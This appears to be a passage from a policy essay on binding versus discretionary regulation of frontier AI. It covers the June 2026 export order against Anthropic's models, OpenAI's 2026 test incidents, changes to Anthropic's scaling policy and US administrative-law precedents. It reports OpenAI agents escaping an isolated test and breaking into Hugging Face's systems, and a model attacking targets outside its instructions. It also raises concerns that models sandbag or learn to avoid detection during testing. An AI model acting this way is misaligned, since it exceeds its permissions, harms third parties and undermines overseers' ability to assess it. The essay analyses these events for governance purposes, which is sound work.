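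METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. It would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that testing a model shortly before release cannot settle whether it has learned to do this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Reasons not to look

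The errors discussed so far have been honest ones, but a fixed penalty also gives the developer a motive to avoid the measurement. Suppose the hypothetical developer expects to earn $100 million a month from its new model, and a statute keeps any model over the threshold off the market for three months. Crossing the threshold would cost the developer $300 million. If it thinks it has a one in five chance of crossing, running the test costs it $60 million on average, even if the test itself is free. A developer that cared only about money would not run a test it could lawfully avoid.

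A company that has already run the test and found that its model crossed the threshold can save the $300 million by keeping quiet. If an official finds out, the model comes off the market for three months, as it would have after an honest report. Hiding the result costs nothing extra unless there is a separate fine, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be small next to $300 million. Never running the test is safer than hiding the result, because concealment leaves behind files and employees who know about it.

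Companies care about more than money, and some invite scrutiny. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to go public, asked METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR then published findings that alarmed many people. But no law attached a consequence to those findings, and a company might be less open if they led to a compulsory pause.

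Companies also have good reasons to withhold information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to speed up too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* predicts that companies will hesitate to share measurements of automated research for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. It suggests that industry or government arrange information-sharing agreements so that no company has to go first.

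### Making a threshold harder to avoid

#### Independent tests

If government or licensed testers examine every covered model at set times, a developer gains nothing by not testing its own models. The testers must also be able to report what they find. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outside testers' access still depends on company policy, and that this falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR reports that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions.

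A statute could give testers access to unreleased models and the strongest known settings, and let them publish their conclusions while keeping the technical details secret. Anthropic left METR free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so conclusions can be separated from technical details in practice.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends lasting support for test-makers outside the AI companies. These test-makers would keep some questions under strict access controls and write new ones every month, so that developers could not train their models on the answers. To catch sandbagging, testers would also need records of what the model did in ordinary use inside the company.

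#### Several trigger variables

Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the one that gave q = 0.14, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. If a model has to cross both thresholds, q rises to 0.32, but the rule catches about 40 of the 50 dangerous models instead of 45. If crossing either threshold is enough, the rule catches nearly all 50, but q falls to 0.09.

A legislature could require a review when either threshold is crossed and a restriction when both are. The second test adds less reliability if the two tend to err in the same way. A model that recognises tests might do badly on both, so the second measure should be of a different kind, such as incidents during internal use.

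#### Scheduled updating

Like compute thresholds, tests go out of date, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading ones often become too easy within two years. The test may also change. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it could re-estimate the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but even a small shift could move a model across a nearby threshold. A statute that refers to a time horizon therefore has to name the version of the test.

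Frequent changes bring back the danger that Kydland and Prescott described, because a company with a model waiting for release will press for a higher threshold. The law could limit this by setting revision dates in advance, perhaps every six months, and applying each new value only to models whose testing had not yet begun. It could also lower the compute threshold by a set factor each year unless the agency published reasons for another number, so the law would become stricter if the agency did nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the threshold stays the same if the agency does nothing, even as developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

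#### Protection for prompt reporters

A developer that immediately reports crossing a threshold should lose less than one that officials catch hiding it. For example, if an honest report brings a 30-day wait that costs the hypothetical developer $100 million, and a discovered concealment brings a six-month ban that costs $600 million, concealment pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. Employees who can safely report concealed results raise that chance.

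American aviation has used a similar bargain for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else sees them. Only a few companies build frontier models, so removing names would do little to hide who reported, and the protection for AI developers would have to come mainly from the lower penalty.

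The protection should exempt developers from punishment but not from safeguards. A developer that promptly reports that its model can break into well-defended networks should avoid the fine and the longer ban, but should still have to secure the model before release.

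## What governments did in 2026 without a binding rule

In the illustrative model, a binding rule loses its advantage if the official would have restricted more than 82 per cent of dangerous AI models without it.

Four episodes in 2026 suggest how officials behave when no rule binds them. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In July agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In August OpenAI learned of an incident at an Australian government portal, and in September it announced that a new model had reached its highest level of cyber risk.

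### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems received it.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of this when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

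Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks on Friday in which the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5.21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

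#### The legal ground

Lutnick used export control law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

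Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

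Neither fits the case well. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The military-intelligence provision also covers only particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to Canadians as well as Russians.

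Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from the department, that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. But the export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of control, even though engineers can with great effort reconstruct the source code from it. The essay treats distillation as a similar case and calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the department, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, and a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

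#### The disputed danger

Officials and Anthropic also disagree about the facts. David Sacks, who advises the administration on technology, said the Amazon technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. It says every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

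Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis, as Just Security pointed out, and the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

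On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, what would lead him to lift the controls, and who would decide. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

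#### How it ended

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and inform officials of malicious activity. Legion then dropped its suit, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export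 Controls in Law360* confirms, so no court decided whether Lutnick had the power he used.

The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first released the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted the safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. At the July hearing, a member asked what would compel the next company to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". This is some evidence that a power can work without repeated use.

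### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. Its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had left an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. An investigation METR published on 26 August found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

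The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Reporting deadlines in the state laws start when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so a developer that fails to notice what its agents are doing faces no deadline. In this case, the victim told the public first.

The official response was slower and milder than in June, although this time a model had broken into somebody else's network. The FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's admission, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in the second week of September, about seven weeks after the admission. No order like the one Anthropic received became public.

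There are reasonable explanations for the difference. The attack was over, and OpenAI was working with the victim. The power that Lutnick stretched in June concerns foreigners' access to technology and would not obviously cover a model that escaped from a test inside its own developer. In Europe, the follow-up consisted of information requests. The Commission gained its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's admission.

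### An Australian portal and a Critical model

OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. California's law allows 15 days to report an incident, and from January New York's will allow 72 hours, but both deadlines apply only to incidents that meet narrow definitions. Neither law would get such a report to the people most concerned, because the state offices may pass reports only to American government bodies.

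The September announcement resembles the invented case of the developer that reported the highest cyber-risk level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level in its safety framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level for cybersecurity, and on 3 September it began the release. The agency in the invented case had a month between the report and the planned release, but anyone who waited for OpenAI's confirmation had two days before the release began.

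OpenAI kept Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The company chose those limits, and no law in force obliged an official to decide whether they were enough. The voluntary federal scheme that Kessler had defended allows for government access up to 30 days before release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its instructions, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute reported this on 28 September, 25 days after Astra went on sale. The filters might well have stopped most of this behaviour in the public version. But if officials had wanted to restrict Astra because of the finding, they would have had to take it away from customers already using it.

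### Inquiries and a voluntary accord

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

On 14 September President Trump dismissed the industry's own calls for regulation, writing that strong rules would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court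 can enforce it. None of its promises obliges the government to respond to the auditor's findings. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

Nobody outside California's government can yet tell whether officials there used any reports they received under SB 53. The first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

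In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, it plans to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to establish the causes and advise Congress. As an informal group, the caucus cannot compel companies to produce documents. Congressional committees can, and Democrats plan to use their new majorities from January to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House Democrats have not settled who would lead this work, because some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel that would take over part of their jurisdiction.

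### Which bills would have applied

The table treats each proposal as if it had been law at the time and the models as if they were large enough to be covered. It leaves out the Australian incident because the answer there depends on whether the system involved was being tested.

| Proposal | Fable 5's safeguards, June | Hugging Face, July | Astra at Critical, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No: nobody had reported a covered incident | Apparently not: the break-in began in a test | No: a test result is not an incident |
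| FRONTIER Act | An order only if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk | A report within 72 hours; an order on the same condition as in June | An order on the same condition |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Government tests before release, with no set consequence | No duty to report the incident | Government tests before release, with no set consequence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release unlawful during the pause | Possibly a crime to possess the models | Release unlawful during the pause |
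| The invented 30-day review | Only if Anthropic's tests had reached its highest cyber-risk level, or could not rule that out | No: it responds to test results | Yes: a decision due by 6 September |

The Kill Switch Act does worst, although its sponsors cited two of these episodes as reasons to pass it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the bill's testing exclusion appears to leave out the Hugging Face break-in. Even without that exclusion, the bill's revenue requirement would be an obstacle to coverage. An unreleased model has earned nothing, and a model in its first months on sale cannot have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year unless officials treat it as the same system as its predecessors. New models could therefore fall outside the bill when people know least about them.

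The FRONTIER Act would have made the June order harder to issue, though not much slower. Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary finding that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same thing, he would have struggled to defend that finding. If he had better evidence, he could have skipped the usual notice and issued a provisional order on the same Friday. The controls lasted 18 days, and a provisional order can last up to 45. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, and Congress would have seen the order.

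The invented review clause would have mattered most for Astra. It applies when a developer says it cannot rule out the highest level, so the 30 days would have started with OpenAI's announcement on 7 August and ended on 6 September, three days after the actual launch. The director could have cleared the release by 3 September, which would have avoided any delay. Either way, she would have published her reasons.

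### Fast, or improvised?

Supporters of discretion can point out that in June officials went from a warning to an order in little more than a day. They did so even though Lutnick had never used the power this way, Congress had passed no AI statute for him to apply, and Anthropic was worth almost a trillion dollars. He lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The episode also counters the common objection that officials risk less by doing nothing than by acting, at least when an administration thinks a model threatens the financial system.

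Officials may still fail to act when they should. The bureau had not added any company to its export blacklist since October 2025, which S&P Global's report, citing CSIS, calls the longest gap since 2008. Its agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. After lawyers for Nvidia, whose chips Megaspeed bought, contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 25 days after the New York Times published a story about a former Megaspeed executive. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

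The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad when Jassy made his phone call. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan add that trust had broken down over which foreign organisations should have Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. This suggests that the call gave some officials an occasion for a policy they already wanted, which is also consistent with Kessler's denial. It is unclear whether a company on good terms with the White House would have received the same letter. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

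Among the order's critics, Representative Trahan described the policy as "No law. No process. No oversight" (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Cato Institute objects that people must be able to know the rules and adjust their conduct beforehand, which a private letter sent three days after a product launch does not allow. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* contends that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track.

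Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, leaves open whether the order was wise. He objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to put together a response from powers not designed for AI, and that the affected company had no fair process. He considers this a serious problem even if the danger was real. Anthropic, too, wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

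The record supports describing the government's June response as both fast and improvised, but it doesn't show how often officials respond correctly. If the government was right about Fable 5, the order restricted a dangerous model, but if Anthropic was right, it mistakenly took a harmless one away from all its users for 18 days. Outsiders can't tell who was right because the evaluation that Kessler mentioned is not public. When a government acts through private letters, nobody, including its successors, can learn how good its judgement is.

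The June episode contains a warning for supporters of binding rules as well. Anthropic expects that someone can find a narrow way round the safeguards of any current model, and it argued that the standard behind the order would halt all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. A statute that required the withdrawal of any model with a known bypass would do exactly that. A workable rule would have to grade bypasses by severity, and Anthropic is drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score:

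- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. Legislators could tie a response to a high score, but the companies whose models would be affected would have written the scale.

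Kessler's warning that the bureau has tools at its disposal depends on an untested reading of the law. A company with little to gain from the government's goodwill could challenge the next letter and refuse to settle. If a court then ruled that using a model over the internet is not an export, the bureau would lose the only power it used against a released model in 2026. That might happen during a more serious emergency than the one in June.

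## Whether binding rules hold when their condition is met

Lutnick's letters relied on a doubtful reading of export law, and a statute written for AI would remove that doubt. But the people a statute binds may still rewrite, postpone or ignore it once its condition is met. How often they do so determines *k*, the chance that a government carries out its own rule. AI companies have faced a similar problem with their own promises, and Congress has faced it with laws on banks, Medicare, food additives and toxic waste.

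### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

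Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even the most capable states could use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that threshold is to research better security, keep central records of all important development work, test the model's behaviour systematically and have an outsider review a risk report. These measures are substantial, but the plan doesn't require the company to stop if they prove inadequate.

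The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose two companies lead the field and the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both carry on. If both pause to add safeguards, it falls to 2 per cent. If only one pauses, the other takes over its customers, and the chance falls only to 9 per cent. A company willing to give up $20 billion to cut the risk by eight percentage points may refuse to do so for one. Anthropic goes further and thinks that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which in this example would put the risk above 10 per cent. A law that bound both companies to pause would achieve the full reduction.

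The argument depends on that middle figure, which nobody has measured. If one company's pause cut the risk to 5 per cent, perhaps because its rival relied on copying its methods, pausing alone would be very valuable.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties that it had met in practice:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
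- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. A RAND report calls the security needed to stop the most capable intelligence services "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from national security agencies.

The first difficulty also weakens cooperation. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When the players don't know where the dangerous threshold lies, contributions collapse, even from those who would prefer to cooperate.

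### What the rewrite shows about promises

Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, so the collective action problem was not new. By 2026 the company was much closer to its own thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

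This looks like the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, in which a plan loses its appeal as the time to carry it out approaches, although the rewrite did not cancel a pause that was about to begin. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. The company also says it chose to change the policy openly before reaching the higher levels, rather than define their safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

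Holden Karnofsky, who worked out much of the detail of if-then commitments in 2024, supported Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, reports that he now considers specific commitments a mistaken strategy and prefers aspirational goals. The post treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

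Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that called for more evaluation. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company gave a technical reason each time, and those reasons may be good. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company changed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule was inconvenient.

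The policy held at least once. To meet the policy's third level, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it did this "at reasonable costs". But the company withdrew its promise to stop work, which could be enormously expensive to keep.

Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body. No outsider can veto a change. California law requires a company to follow its own published framework, but this may do little to hold Anthropic to the policy. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for that law, and a court might enforce that document instead of the policy the public debates.

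Anthropic has since moved partway back. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations where the policy doesn't require it. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the costly six-week delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk.

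Anthropic's pause is an example of a company accepting a real loss without a binding rule, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. But Anthropic chose when the pause began and how long it would last, and no threshold triggered it. The company also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, although Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for the industry. Competition would explain the gap, though that is a guess about his reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI improving itself, but calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

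### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before it continues.

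Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with one careful rival and one careless one, because it has no secure lead and not all of its competitors are safe. That is probably the most common situation in a competitive industry, and it is also when the company would lose the most by pausing. A third clause calls for Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but doesn't require a delay.

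In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause of this kind, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. The conditions make it stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can also reject its safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board.

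OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that partly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards, and it paused some training. Two weeks later it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. A company in this position may tighten or loosen a rule, but either way it is revising the rule while it has a valuable model waiting.

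*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* explains that companies resist fixed triggers because publishing one limits their freedom to act under competitive pressure and exposes the trade-offs they make. A statute would bind domestic rivals too, but it would depend on Congress, an agency and the courts, each of which could fail to act in its own way.

### What Congress can tie to a finding

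American law has long allowed Congress to set a consequence in advance and let an official decide whether its condition has been met. Under a tariff law of 1890, sugar, coffee, tea and hides entered the country duty-free. If the president found that a country selling these goods taxed American products in a way he considered unequal and unreasonable, the law required him to suspend the exemption. Duties that Congress had already set would then apply, such as 3 cents a pound on coffee and 10 cents on tea.

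In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court rejected importers' argument that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the president. The Court held that Congress had made the law and the president only had to determine "the event upon which its expressed will was to take effect".

The Court went further in *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). A 1922 law let the president change a tariff by up to half to match the difference between production costs at home and abroad. After an investigation by the Tariff Commission, President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound, and an importer sued. The Court upheld the increase because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. It applied the same test in 2025, when it upheld the fee that pays for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas.

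Congress could therefore make a restriction on a frontier model depend on a finding by the Commerce Secretary. The law could fix the restriction beforehand, as in *Field*, or adjust it by a formula, as in *Hampton*. A law that let a private testing group decide which companies the government must restrict would be more open to challenge, because courts are wary of giving private bodies power over other businesses. An official could avoid most of this problem by reviewing and adopting the group's result.

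These cases settle what Congress may do, but they don't ensure that anyone makes the finding. Under the 1890 law, the president had a duty to act once he was satisfied that a foreign tariff was unfair, but nobody could force him to reach that conclusion. An AI law with the same structure would have the same gap.

### What a court can order

If an agency does nothing, an outsider can ask a court to make it act, but *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) shows how hard that is. Prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court presumed that courts cannot review such refusals, because an agency must weigh its chances of success and its other priorities, and judges are badly placed to do that.

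Congress can overcome the presumption by telling the agency when it must enforce the law. The Court contrasted the prisoners' case with an earlier one about a disputed union election. Under the statute in that case, the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a complaint and sue if he finds probable cause, and the Court had allowed limited review of his reasons for not suing.

Even a statute that says the government "shall" act may be unenforceable in court. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that federal law required immigration officials to arrest certain people whom the government had chosen not to pursue. The Supreme Court held that the states lacked standing because the government's failure to arrest other people was not a legally recognised injury that entitled them to sue. An AI statute that ordered the government to prosecute developers could meet the same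 objection.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups said that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress had told it to preserve in a condition fit to become wilderness. The Court unanimously refused to intervene because a judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and the duty not to impair the land was too general. The Court also held that statements in the bureau's land-use plan about what it "will" do were not normally binding commitments that a court could enforce. Triggers that an agency writes into its own plans, such as the one for mule deer at Pinedale, are therefore harder to enforce in court than triggers in a statute.

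This affects drafting considerably. The wordings below are invented, and the right-hand column is an interpretation of these cases, not a settled rule.

| Wording in an AI statute | What a court could probably order |
|---|---|
| "The agency shall protect the public from dangerous models." | Nothing, because the duty is too general |
| "The agency may restrict a model at the highest cyber level." | Nothing, because the agency may choose not to |
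| "The agency shall publish a decision within 30 days of a report." | A decision, but not a particular one |
| "The agency shall restrict any model that its testers place at the highest cyber level." | A restriction, if the testers have made that finding and the person suing has standing |
| "No developer may release a model at the highest cyber level without a permit." | An order against the developer, if the statute lets someone other than the agency sue |

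The last wording avoids most of the problem, since it binds the developer directly. If the hypothetical developer released its model on 1 April without a permit, it would be breaking the law even if the agency had taken no action.

### Bank capital and the 2 per cent line

In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many lost more money, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with rules called prompt corrective action, which sort banks into five classes by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

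A bank that falls into the third class must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth and on payments to shareholders. A bank enters the lowest class when its tangible equity, roughly its capital without assets such as goodwill, falls to 2 per cent of its total assets. Regulators then have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship or, with the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), to take another course and record why it would serve better. They can extend that course for a time, but can continue it indefinitely only if the bank meets strict conditions.

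Regulators have mostly followed these rules, so the rules held in the narrow sense, but they did much less to prevent losses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that more than 300 institutions had failed since 2007, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Most banks that went through the process because of weak capital failed or remained in trouble.

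This is largely because the measure relies on a bank's accounts, which may record a loan at close to its original value long after the borrower has got into difficulty. Suppose a bank reports $10 billion of assets and $200 million of tangible equity, exactly 2 per cent. If its assets are really worth 5 per cent less than it reports, it has lost $500 million and owes $300 million more than it owns, so regulators who close it on the day it reaches the 2 per cent threshold are too late to prevent a shortfall.

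An official can also help a bank stay above a capital threshold. In May 2008, a senior regulator allowed IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, to count $18 million it received that month as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top capital category on paper. IndyMac failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

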